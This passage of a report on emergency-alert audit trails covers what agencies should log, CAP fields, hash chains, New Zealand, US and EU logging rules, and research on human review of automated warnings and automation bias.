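| What did the system and the staff know? | Washington State has not said what its staff could see before they sounded the tsunami sirens by mistake |
| Which rule applied? | New Zealand's national agency had no document that set out a rationale for its phone alert of July 2025 |
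| Who or what decided? | Investigators could not settle whether Hawaii's officer believed in the missile or chose the wrong menu item |
| What did the agency send? | In Los Angeles County, the officer's screen had the right area, but the federal gateway did not store it |
| Who could receive it? | Phones in Los Angeles County kept sounding old alerts while tracking systems showed no active messages |
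| When did the agency correct it? | Accounts of the false US national alert of 1971 mention cancellations at different times |

If an alert was late or never sent, the investigator also has to find out why, and a file of sent messages doesn't show that. In Kerr County, Texas, the only record of when the firefighter requested an alert is the audio the dispatch centre kept.

### The record, field by field

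The next table lists what an agency should record for each possible alert. The examples come from the invented flood alert for Mill Lane. The last column shows whether a Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) message supplies the item.

| Item | Example | In the CAP message? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Gauge 12 rises 2.1 m in one minute | No, but the optional "source" field can name the gauge |
| Sensor health | Gauge 12 reports "normal" | No |
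| Software and model version | Flood model 3.2, settings of 2 March | No |
| Trigger rule and limit | Propose an alert above 5 per cent | No |
| Score | 62 per cent | Only as a band, here "Likely" |
| Rejected alternatives | Wait for gauge 14, downstream | No |
| What the operator saw | A copy of the screen | No |
| Approvals | Officer B, from another site | No |
| Overrides and reasons | Officer A suspends gauge 12: "crew at work" | No |
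| Exact message | "Flash flood: leave Mill Lane now" | Yes |
| Area | Mill Lane and Lower Bridge Street | Yes, as the sender intended it |
| Gateway responses | Network B rejects the message | Partly, through separate reply messages |
| Correction | Cancellation at 3:26 p.m. | Yes, in a later message |

The audit trail should record each sensor's condition along with its readings, which mean little without it. USGS could explain the false ShakeAlert alert of December 2025 station by station only because it could tell which stations had faults.

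The audit trail should record the model's version because the agency may update the model the following week. With the old version, its settings and the recorded readings, an investigator can run the case again. If the second run gives a different score, something that affected the decision is missing from the record. An agency can try this on a quiet day to test whether its records are complete.

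A copy of the operator's screen protects the operator as well as the public. An investigator who has every reading and knows the outcome may think the mistake was obvious, when the operator had only a map and one number to go on.

Officers must be able to enter the reason for an override quickly. A short menu with choices such as "sensor fault", "report from the scene" and "duplicate" lets them do this in one tap, and they can add details later in a separate, timestamped entry. The later entry is weaker evidence because by then the officer knows how the event turned out.

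#### CAP fields as evidence

CAP's certainty field is too coarse to show whether an agency followed its trigger rule. "Possible" covers probabilities up to about 50 per cent. Alerts sent at 45 per cent and 2 per cent could therefore have the same label, although a rule that requires at least 5 per cent allows only the first.

An agency can store the alert's identifier in its internal log so that an investigator can match the log entry to the alert. This is simpler than putting the score and model version in the alert itself. OASIS provides an optional "parameter" field that could hold them, but a public alert would publish both, and other agencies' software might not recognise them. Another optional field, "incidents", can link several messages about one flood.

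A receiving system can answer an alert with a message of type "Ack", which confirms receipt and acceptance, or "Error", which rejects the alert and should explain why in a note. These messages are useful evidence of how the system handled the alert, but they don't show whether any phone sounded it. Phones do not reply to a cell broadcast, so the agency can record only which networks accepted the alert and which masts transmitted it, if the operators supply that information.

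A digital signature in a CAP message is also incomplete evidence. The format makes signatures optional, and receiving software must not reject a signed message just because it cannot check the signature. The log should therefore record whether the gateway checked the signature, the result, and the account and key used for the message.

### Text that software writes

When a language model drafts or translates an alert, the record should also contain the full prompt, the model's exact output and every change a person made. The prompt includes any forecast, map data or template that the software added without showing it to the officer. The same prompt can produce different wording the next time, so an investigator can't recover a lost draft by running the model again.

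The audit trail should record the prompt, the model's output, the approved text and the gateway's copy, so that an investigator can compare them and find the step where an instruction changed. If an alert tells people to "stay indoors" when the agency meant "move inland", the error could have come from the prompt, the model, an officer's typing, or equipment along the route that swapped one template for another.

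If an outside company runs the model, the company may replace it without telling the agency, so the contract should require the company to state the model version with every draft. For translations, the agency should keep the text in both languages and record whether anyone who reads the second language checked the translation.

Records of rejected drafts would also let an agency count how often its officers correct the software, a figure missing for Mauritania's flood-warning system.

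### Alerts that nobody sent

An agency that records only the alerts it sends can count its false alerts but not its missed ones. Such a log also gives staff a reason not to send an alert, because managers can review only the alerts that went out.

Recording everything in full would be expensive. Software that assesses one river every minute makes 525,600 assessments a year, nearly all of them uneventful. The system could keep every score, which takes little space, and save the full record when:

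- the score reaches half the sending limit, or 2.5 per cent if the limit is 5 per cent;
- a sensor drops out or reports a fault;
- a person blocks, changes or requests an alert.

A broken gauge could still produce a low score during a real flood without triggering a fault report. The system should therefore also keep all raw readings for a period such as 60 days, and keep them longer if anyone reports a flood in that time. It can store each unsent proposal as a CAP message with the status "Draft", so that an investigator can compare its text and area with those of later alerts.

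The audit trail should record requests from people even when the software has proposed nothing. When a firefighter asks for an alert, the dispatcher should be able to log the request with one keystroke and then add who has to decide. In Kerr County, where accounts of the delay differ widely, two such entries would have settled much of the dispute.

A crashed program writes nothing, so its log looks the same as it would on a quiet night. To distinguish the two, the software can write a short entry every minute to confirm that it is running. If those entries stop at 2:10 a.m. and a flood arrives at 3:00, the investigator knows to look for a fault at 2:10.

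### A worked log for Mill Lane

In this invented case, a crew starts cleaning river gauge 12 without telling the duty officers. The water would take about six minutes to travel from gauge 12 to gauge 14, and the agency's review window is seven minutes.

| Entry | Time (p.m.) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:14:02 | Gauge 12 | Level up 2.1 m in one minute; health "normal" |
| 2 | 3:14:06 | Flood model 3.2 | Score 62 per cent, limit 5 per cent; proposes an alert; rejects waiting for gauge 14 because only one minute would remain for review |
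| 3 | 3:14:10 | Drafting software | Prompt; draft headline "Flash flood: avoid Mill Lane" |
| 4 | 3:14:25 | Alert system | Calls Officer A |
| 5 | 3:15:40 | Officer A | Acknowledges; the screen shows gauge 12, the score and a map |
| 6 | 3:18:30 | Officer A | Changes the headline to "Flash flood: leave Mill Lane now"; reason "homes at risk" |
| 7 | 3:19:35 | Officer B | Approves the alert from another site |
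| 8 | 3:20:00 | Alert system | Sends FLOOD-0417 to Mill Lane and Lower Bridge Street |
| 9 | 3:20:04 | Network A | Accepts and retransmits |
| 10 | 3:20:05 | Network B | Rejects; error code for an unreadable area |
| 11 | 3:20:10 | Gauge 14 | No rise, although the model expected one by now |
| 12 | 3:22:30 | Officer A | Takes a call from the crew at gauge 12 |
| 13 | 3:22:50 | Officer A | Stops the broadcast; suspends gauge 12 for 30 minutes; reason "crew at work" |
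| 14 | 3:24:40 | Officer B | Checks a street camera and sees no flood |
| 15 | 3:26:00 | Alert system | Sends FLOOD-0418, which cancels FLOOD-0417 |
| 16 | 3:26:05 | Alert system | Sends FLOOD-0419, a readable correction |
| 17 | 3:26:09 | Networks A and B | A retransmits the correction; B rejects it |

An investigator with only the CAP messages would learn that gauge 12 prompted an alert at 3:20 and that the agency withdrew it six minutes later. The full log also shows three problems that the agency can fix.

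Gauge 12 reported "normal" while people were working on it, so the agency needs a maintenance setting that crews switch on before they touch a gauge. Gauge 14's reading contradicted the alert at 3:20:10, but the software notified nobody. Officer A learned of the mistake from the crew 2 minutes and 20 seconds later. The software should have raised an alarm as soon as the expected rise did not appear.

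The third problem is that Network B rejected the alert because it could not read the area, so its customers received nothing. Nobody at the agency had noticed the rejection by the time the log ended. The failure was unrelated to the alert being false, and in a real flood those customers would have missed the warning.

The log also shows that Officer A changed the headline 2 minutes and 50 seconds after acknowledging the call, which is nearly half of the 5 minutes and 58 seconds between the reading and the alert. Officer A may have been checking carefully or struggling with the software. The log doesn't record which, so the investigator still has to ask.

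### Making changes visible with a hash chain

People who might lose their jobs over a false alert may be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses the same kind of fingerprint, or hash, as a message signature, and each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, followed by the content of entry n)

Here H is the hash function. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

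| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Network B rejects the message | 5e10 | a41c |
| 11 | Gauge 14: no rise | a41c | 7d02 |
| 12 | Officer A takes a call from the crew | 7d02 | c9f3 |

Suppose a technician wants to hide that gauge 14 contradicted the alert, and changes entry 11 to "Gauge 14: no data". This changes the entry's fingerprint from 7d02 to e815. Entry 12 still contains 7d02, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

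A technician with full control of the log can recalculate entries 12 to 17 as well, so that the chain looks intact. This takes a computer less than a second. To detect this, the agency can send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as the regional office, every minute. The rewritten chain will end in a different fingerprint from the one the office holds. A fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a long entry, so the agency can share it without sharing the log.

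The chain reveals changes to an entry after it was written, but it can't show that the entry was true or that every event was logged. If Officer B had logged the camera check without looking at the camera, or Officer A had never logged the crew's call, all the links would still match.

Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but deleting the last few leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, unless the regional office already holds a later fingerprint. Edits made before the next fingerprint is sent off-site also can't be detected, so sending a fingerprint every minute is much better than sending one a day.

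Other people's records can expose some false or missing entries. The telephone system would show the crew's call at 3:22, and the mobile networks keep their own records of what they received. In New Zealand, the National Emergency Management Agency provides a public map of live alerts and encourages alerting agencies to use a CAP feed that shows the components of each current message. Anyone who saves that feed has a copy of the message that the sender can't alter.

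The regional office should also hold an encrypted copy of the whole log, because a fingerprint can prove that a record has changed but can't restore one destroyed by fire or ransomware. An agency that kept its only log in the CodeRED alert service could have lost more than seven months of entries in the attack of November 2025.

#### Clocks and delays

Investigators often need to combine records from several organisations, so their clocks have to agree. Suppose the computer that records Officer B's approval runs 40 seconds fast. It would log the approval at 3:20:15, which is 15 seconds after the alert went out, and an officer who followed the rule would appear to have broken it. Every machine should take its time from a common source and log how far its clock had drifted at each check. Even if the clocks are wrong, the order of entries within one hash chain shows the order in which the log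 received them.

CAP timestamps give the time to the whole second and its offset from universal time. The offset shows which 1:30 a.m. is meant on the autumn night when clocks go back and that time occurs twice. Whole seconds are precise enough for a flood, but an earthquake system's internal log needs fractions of a second.

Logging should never hold up an alert. If an earthquake system waited one second for the log server to confirm each entry, fewer people would get the warning before the shaking reached them. If the server were down, there might be no warning at all. The system should send the alert and write the entry at the same time, keeping a local copy of the entry until the server confirms it. A crash at that moment could lose the last entry, but the gateway should still have a record of the alert.

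### What New Zealand, the United States and the EU require

#### New Zealand's report within three working days

An agency that issues a phone alert in New Zealand must report to the national director of civil defence within three working days. The system sends the agency's responsible managers and its on-call email address a link to an electronic form. The report on a Friday evening alert would normally be due the following Wednesday, when staff should still remember the details.

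On the form, the agency first explains how the alert met the criteria of certainty, severity and urgency. It then gives its view on matters such as alert fatigue and whether the public would have expected an alert. The last part covers the message itself, from the sender's name to the web link. The agency also says whether, in hindsight, the instructions were confusing or contradictory.

To answer these questions, the agency has to explain its judgement, and an automatic log can't supply that explanation. But the form has no questions about when the agency learned of the hazard, when it decided, who approved the alert, what the sensors showed or which networks delivered the alert. It also doesn't cover whether the hazard turned out to be real or whether the agency sent a correction. An agency could add all this in the comment boxes, and its own log may contain some of it.

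The larger gap is that an agency has to file a report only if it sends an alert, so it doesn't have to report an emergency for which it sent none. The agencies' user group, which meets every two months to review recent alerts, could close this gap by also reviewing serious emergencies that had no alert. An agency that sends an alert two hours late does have to complete the form, but the form has no question about the delay.

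#### US gateway logs

The US rule covers a later part of the chain, the gateways where mobile operators receive alerts from the federal system. The FCC published it in the Federal Register in November 2016, when the logging requirement still needed approval from the federal budget office (FCC (2016)). Syfert's *47 C.F.R. § 10.320*, a copy of the rule from June 2026, sets out what operators that take part in phone alerts must log:

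- the attributes of every alert message that reaches the gateway;
- the time the gateway received it, and the time it retransmitted or rejected it;
- the specific error code for any rejection.

Operators must keep logs of active and cancelled alerts for at least 12 months and give them to the FCC and FEMA on request. Emergency management agencies can also obtain the logs if they protect their confidentiality at least as well as the federal Freedom of Information Act does, according to FindLaw.

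These times and error codes are hard evidence from a party that didn't decide to send the alert. In the Mill Lane case, they would have revealed Network B's rejection. But the rule doesn't cover the masts, so the log doesn't have to show where the alert was broadcast. This information matters more now because the FCC proposed in June 2026 to end exceptions that often cause phones in the wrong places to receive alerts (FCC, 2026). A list of the masts that transmitted each alert would help show whether an operator had met the stricter proposed standard. Comments on the proposals closed on 31 August, with replies due in September.

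#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Whether that class includes public-alert software is a separate legal question.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people from features such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. An alert system needs this information just as much, but its developer would have to choose to record it.

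Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A third party might hold logs that neither controls, so an agency's contract should guarantee it a copy. Providers must also give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request, and their instructions must describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret them (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

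An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*).

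#### How the three compare

| | New Zealand report | US gateway log | EU AI Act logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps or writes it | The agency that sent the alert | Mobile operators | The system's provider and deployer |
| Main content | Reasons for sending and quality of the message | Message attributes, times and error codes | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| Time limit | Due in three working days | Kept for at least 12 months | Kept for at least six months |
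| Who can see it | The national director | FCC and FEMA; other agencies on conditions | Authorities, on a reasoned request |
| Alerts considered but not sent | No | No | Possibly, depending on the system's design |

Even together, the three would leave gaps in the Mill Lane record. New Zealand's form would record why the officers thought a flood was likely, the US log would show Network B's rejection, and a well-designed EU log would contain the model's score and perhaps the reading from gauge 14. None of them specifically requires a copy of the officer's screen, the reason for an override, or the prompt and edits behind a drafted message.

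Six months is also a short time to keep records of a disputed alert. The inspector general and the Texas legislature published their reports on the July 2025 flood in 2026, and a log from the night of the flood, if kept for only six months, could have expired in early January. An agency should stop automatic deletion as soon as anyone questions an alert or reports a missed one. It should keep scores and outcomes for as long as it runs the system, to test the model's calibration for rare events.

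### Privacy, security and public release

An audit trail can contain officers' names, callers' phone numbers and recordings of people in distress. When people sign up for a service, the log usually needs only the number of messages sent to each area, not the list of recipients. The log can also identify officers by role and number, with their names in a separate list that only investigators can open.

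Removing a caller's name from an entry in a hash chain breaks the link. The usual solution is to store the name elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the agency can later delete the name and leave the chain intact. A fingerprint of a phone number alone is not safe, because a computer can quickly calculate the fingerprints of all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the number before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, and the agency deletes that value along with the number.

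The log should never contain passwords or private keys. It will still contain details that could help an attacker, such as how many sensors must agree or which malformed message a network rejects. The people who run the alert software should be able to add entries but not change them, and someone outside their team should manage the log.

Officials can obtain these records more easily than the public can. In New Zealand, an agency may answer questions about alerts it has issued, but it must notify the national agency before it releases information about the alert system, and it needs approval to mention another agency or a supplier publicly. It must not comment on the performance of mobile operators or the software vendor. This rule prevents agencies from blaming an operator before anyone has checked the facts, but it could also keep residents from learning that an alert was late because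 a network failed.

It would be better to publish a short summary within the same three working days and a fuller account by a stated date. For Mill Lane, the summary could read: "At 3:20 p.m. on 14 March, the county told people to leave Mill Lane because of a flood. There was no flood. A crew was cleaning a river gauge. We sent a correction at 3:26 p.m. Customers of Network B received neither message, and we are working with the company to find out why." This summary names no officer and contains very little information that an attacker could use.

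The agency should publish the same kind of summary when a flood arrives without an alert. Residents may not know that the software proposed a warning or that someone asked for one, so they wouldn't know to request the record of the decision.

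## How well people supervise automated warnings

Records of overrides and unsent alerts let an agency work out whether its reviewers do more good than harm. A reviewer can stop false alerts, but also delays true ones and sometimes blocks them by mistake.

### When review is worth the delay

Suppose software proposes alerts and an officer reviews each one before it goes out. As in the sending threshold, p is the probability that the hazard is real, B is the benefit of a timely warning and C is the harm from a false alert. Let c be the share of false alerts the officer blocks, w the share of true alerts the officer blocks, and D the benefit each true alert loses through delay.

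A proposed alert is false with probability 1 − p, and review then saves cC on average. It is true with probability p, and review then loses wB through wrongful blocks and D through delay. Review therefore helps, on average, when

(1 − p)cC > p(wB + D)

Solving for p gives

p < cC / (cC + wB + D)

Let C be 1 and B be 20, as before. The officer stops 80 per cent of false alerts (c = 0.8) and blocks 1 per cent of true ones (w = 0.01). The officer's delay reduces the value of each true alert by 0.1 units (D = 0.1). The table shows the effect on 100 proposed alerts.

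| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alerts | 90 and 10 | 30 and 70 |
| Harm avoided by stopping false alerts | 8 | 56 |
| Benefit lost to wrongful blocks | 18 | 6 |
| Benefit lost to delay | 9 | 3 |
| Net effect of review | −19 | +47 |

When proposed alerts have a 90 per cent probability of being true (p = 0.9), the officer stops eight false alerts and blocks, on average, slightly less than one true alert. Blocking one true alert does more than twice as much harm as stopping the eight false ones prevents. Review breaks even at p = 0.8/1.1, or about 73 per cent. An agency with a well-calibrated model could therefore send proposals above that score automatically and have an officer review the rest.

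The result depends heavily on w, the share of true alerts the officer blocks. At p = 0.3, blocking one true alert in ten turns the gain of 47 into a loss of 7. An inattentive officer who stops only 40 per cent of false alerts, but blocks no more true ones than before, still produces a gain of 19. For hazards where B is much larger than C, a reviewer who blocks too readily does more damage than one who lets some false alerts through.

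Better software also reduces the value of review. In the tests of the Swiss thunderstorm models, 56 per cent of the older system's alarms were false, compared with 38 per cent of the new one's. With the values above, the same officer would add about 32 units per 100 alerts to the older system and 12 to the new one.

For an earthquake, a ten-second review can remove nearly all the benefit of the alert. If D is 20, review helps only when p is below 3.8 per cent, which is less than the 4.8 per cent needed to justify sending the alert.

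The formula covers only alerts that the software proposes. It does not count the benefit of an officer warning people of a flood the software missed, and an agency could lose that benefit if it removed its reviewers.

### Forecasters and automated storm tracking

The published tests closest to alert work are trials by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes three weeks of trials each year from 2014 to 2017. Thirty forecasters took part, counting three who came twice. They worked on live storms and on past storms replayed as if live. Their warnings did not go to the public, but from 2015 emergency managers used them to make simulated decisions, such as when to sound sirens.

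The software drew an outline around each storm, estimated the probability of severe weather and projected the storm's path. It updated severe thunderstorms about every two minutes. Forecasters could work at four levels of automation:

| Level | Outline of the storm | Probability, movement and text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software, with changes by the forecaster |
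| 3 | Software | Software, with changes by the forecaster |
| 4 | Software | Software |

In 2015, forecasters produced about 60 per cent of their forecasts entirely by hand. In 2016, they left the outline to the software in more than 80 per cent of forecasts. The 2017 figures were more balanced, although level 3 was still the most common. The storm model changed little in this period, and Karstens and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to changes in the tools. The design of the controls therefore strongly affected how much the forecasters supervised the software.

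In 2016, a design fault made some of that supervision useless. The controls for editing an outline still appeared when the software was managing it. Forecasters adjusted the outline and issued the forecast, but the system did not save their changes. The developers separated the controls in 2017, and forecasts at level 3 then took less time.

Forecasters took over when the automation made too many mistakes. In 2015, the software marked so many possible tornadoes that forecasters deleted its outlines and drew their own. They also took over when two storms merged or one split, because the software could lose track of the original storm. Taking over fixed the error but gave the forecaster another storm to update by hand. The developers then changed the system to keep the forecaster's version on the screen, hide any overlapping automatic outline and let the forecaster decide what to do.

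Even at the two shared levels, forecasters changed the text and the probability forecast more than 80 per cent of the time. They changed a storm's speed or direction in 40 to 50 per cent of cases. They changed its outline in about 10 per cent of cases in 2016 and 20 per cent in 2017. Their use of the software's initial probability rose from about 5 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in 2017, after the developers added a forecast of how that probability would change.

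An override rate does not show whether forecasters' changes improved the warnings. Researchers compared the warning areas that nine forecasters issued in the 2017 trial with the same areas after removing all human changes. About 75 per cent of the forecasters' areas contained a report of severe weather at the time it occurred, compared with about 70 per cent of the automatic versions. Both versions covered about 60 per cent of all reports at that time. The automatic areas did slightly better 20 to 35 minutes ahead, and the forecasters' areas did better beyond 40 minutes.

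This modest gain seems to have come mainly from enlarging the areas. Removing only the forecasters' added margins lowered the figure to 69 per cent. A larger area will include more reports even if the forecaster has no information that the software lacks. The comparison also tested only the edits, because in every version forecasters had chosen which storms to warn about.

Some of the forecasters' changes made the forecasts worse. *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* (Harrison, Karstens and McGovern, 2017) reports that forecasters in the first three years had difficulty understanding the basis of the automated guidance, which in many instances led to "frequent, and sometimes detrimental, adjustments". The paper does not give the share of adjustments that did harm, so it cannot supply a value for w.

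NOAA has since given selected forecast offices a fully automated version to use during real storms. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software helped forecasters decide how large an area to warn and whether to extend a warning. It somewhat overstated the danger, which forecasters found useful for anticipating how a storm would develop. In trials from 2021 to 2024, forecasters typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities of 25 to 60 per cent and severe thunderstorm warnings at 40 to 75 per cent. Nearly all of these probabilities are below the 73 per cent break-even point, so a short delay for a competent reviewer should usually be worthwhile.

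Calhoun and colleagues also found that forecasters' probabilities for the same storm differed much less when the software supplied a first estimate. This makes warnings more consistent, but forecasters would also agree more if they had all copied the same mistake.

NOAA is now testing software that recommends warnings to forecasters. The test could fill the largest gap in the evidence if NOAA recorded how many false and how many true recommendations forecasters rejected, and how long each decision took.

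### Automation bias in other work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead an officer to approve a false alert, or to do nothing during a real flood because the software has not raised an alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tail, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After their first answer, they usually received advice from what the researchers described as an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

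On the easier tasks with AI advice, whether correct or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as age and practice scores. The cadets therefore resisted about 92 per cent of the wrong advice and the public about 82 per cent, close to the value of 0.8 used for c above.

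The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. It counts everyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, apparently including people whose first answer already agreed with it. If they were included, 236 cadets with five easier tasks each and AI advice in four-ninths of them would produce about 524 trials, close to the 516 the study analysed. The 45 per cent figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate of w.

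The task resembles alert work in its time pressure and in the kind of mistake it could cause. But participants could check the easier answers against a picture, while a duty officer may have nothing similar to check against. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer usually starts from the software's draft. The experiment also could not test whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm, which matters for missed alerts.

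In some other studies, people were more easily misled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial. An algorithm's risk score did not make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. The review also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The dermatologists resemble duty officers more closely because they were doing familiar work, but they rarely have to make a diagnosis within minutes.

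The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The finding about effort probably applies to alert software too, although labelling data is very different from issuing a flood warning. If approving a draft warning takes one click and correcting the area it covers takes twelve, more faulty warnings are likely to go out.

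Experiments with people who have no stake in the task may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of those nine used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, three studies found much weaker evidence and four found none. This is encouraging for duty officers, although an expert in floods may not have practice at spotting faulty software.

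*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier findings on the effect of time pressure conflict, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. An agency should therefore test its officers at the speed their hazard requires.

### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

C depends partly on whether a false alert makes people less likely to respond to the next real one. Most of the evidence comes from US tornado warnings.

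*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties since 1986 across areas with different false alarm ratios and found that a higher ratio significantly increased deaths and injuries. This is strong evidence because it concerns actual casualties. However, areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to detect, and a statistical comparison can only adjust for the differences it includes.

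The tornadoes of 2011 seemed to support the view that frequent false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. Almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and James Spann, a television meteorologist there, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*) that he had no doubt the high false-alarm ratio had killed people. After a devastating tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service found that many residents had become complacent about sirens because they seemed to sound so often.

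Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and reached a different conclusion. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. People overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. Those who thought the ratio was higher were more likely to take shelter.

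The surveys covered 4,162 adults but relied on self-reports, which may overstate how cautiously people behave. They also could not include anyone who had died after ignoring a warning. Still, they cast doubt on the usual explanation for the casualty figures, because people who do not know their local ratio can't be responding to it directly. They may instead respond to their own experience of sirens, as in Joplin.

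The UCL Warning Research Centre's multi-hazard briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings with a high false alarm ratio become less effective over time, but that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open. A prompt, honest correction may therefore reduce the harm from a false alert.

These findings suggest that repeated false alarms can weaken later responses, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If one false alert led 1 per cent of people to ignore the next real warning, C would increase by 0.2 units and the sending threshold would rise from 4.8 to 5.7 per cent. If 10 per cent ignored it, C would be 3 and the threshold 13 per cent. The break-even point for review would rise from 73 to 89 per cent, so an agency would have good reason to check more of its alerts. But even this large effect would not justify waiting until a hazard is more likely than not.

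The findings may not apply to a single dramatic mistake. People in tornado areas hear warnings regularly and know that most tornadoes miss them. A false missile alert, or sirens for a tsunami on the other side of the Pacific, might damage trust more, or people might forgive it more easily as an exception.

An agency can also reduce false alarms too far. The Christian Science Monitor reports that US forecasters have been missing more tornadoes and giving shorter notice. Any assessment of the benefit of fewer false alarms must also include the people who received no warning.

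### The dispute over human approval

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that safety depends more on the design of an AI system than on a person's power to override it. He is writing about AI in public services and crisis response generally. He thinks late human intervention is often too slow, too inconsistent, and too dependent on the human biases and information gaps that the system was meant to address.

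Santoro's first example is a police dispatch system that sends too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Correcting each recommendation would leave the cause in place, so he wants the designers to examine the training data and decide how to balance fairness against efficiency. In his second example, police are looking for a suspicious white van. Officers might notice an odd route or time of day, and he argues that if such clues are systematic enough to guide people, the designers should build them into the model.

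He would still have people set the system's goals and limits, test it under realistic conditions and watch its results for unintended effects. When it failed, investigators would ask why the designers had not anticipated the failure.

Both examples are hypothetical, and he offers no measurements. In the dispatch example, sending a police car to one street leaves fewer for the others, so an override can harm people elsewhere, whereas an officer can correct a flood alert for one valley without reducing the warnings available to others.

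Good evidence still supports his main point. An earthquake leaves no time for approval, so the safeguards have to be in the software. In the NOAA trials, changes to the controls greatly altered how forecasters used the automation. In Washington, people sounded the tsunami sirens by mistake, which a simple check of the warning's area would have prevented.

The best case for mandatory human approval begins with the fact that designers can only guard against faults they have thought of, and they are least likely to have tested for the rarest ones. A person can notice that a river reading makes no sense and phone someone on site, even if no rule covers the situation. An alert can also reach millions of people at once, so an error that a ten-minute call would have exposed can do widespread harm. On this view, approval has to be mandatory because tired or hurried staff will skip an optional check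 exactly when they need it.

Several failures support this argument. ShakeAlert's designers had not adequately protected it against the combination of faults that produced the false alert of December 2025. In Hawaii, a second officer would probably have stopped the missile alert, because everyone else in the room knew about the drill. After NOAA's forecasters reported false tornado detections near wind farms, which the developers had missed, the developers added a filter to remove them.

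The wind farm case partly supports Santoro too, because the lasting solution was a change to the software. But that change came only after people using the system during real storms noticed the problem. An agency that removed its reviewers might not learn about such faults until the public complained.

Requiring an officer to approve every alert is a poor general rule because it treats all hazards alike. Mandatory approval makes sense only where there is plenty of time for review, the system's proposed alerts are often wrong, and a tested default takes effect if the officer misses the deadline. A tsunami from across the ocean often meets these conditions. For a flash flood, an agency would do better to send the alert automatically and have an officer ready to correct it.

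### What helps a reviewer

#### Independent information

A review is more independent if the officer reads the original source before the draft, and the software can enforce that order. For a distant tsunami, the software could prompt the officer to enter the coasts named in the bulletin before showing the proposed warning area, and then highlight any differences. This takes perhaps 20 seconds.

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the river camera may therefore help an officer more than a page explaining how the model reached its score.

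#### Displayed uncertainty

"62 per cent, based on one gauge" gives an officer more information than "flood detected". But showing several measures of uncertainty on one screen can be confusing. In NOAA's 2016 trial, forecasters had to give both a probability trend and a confidence label from "low" to "high", and they found it hard to keep the two consistent. The developers combined them the following year.

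Labels about a system's reliability also have to be true. Cadets at West Point changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public changed their answers at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on the label. Trained staff may be more influenced by such a label than the public, so an agency should base the label on recent test results.

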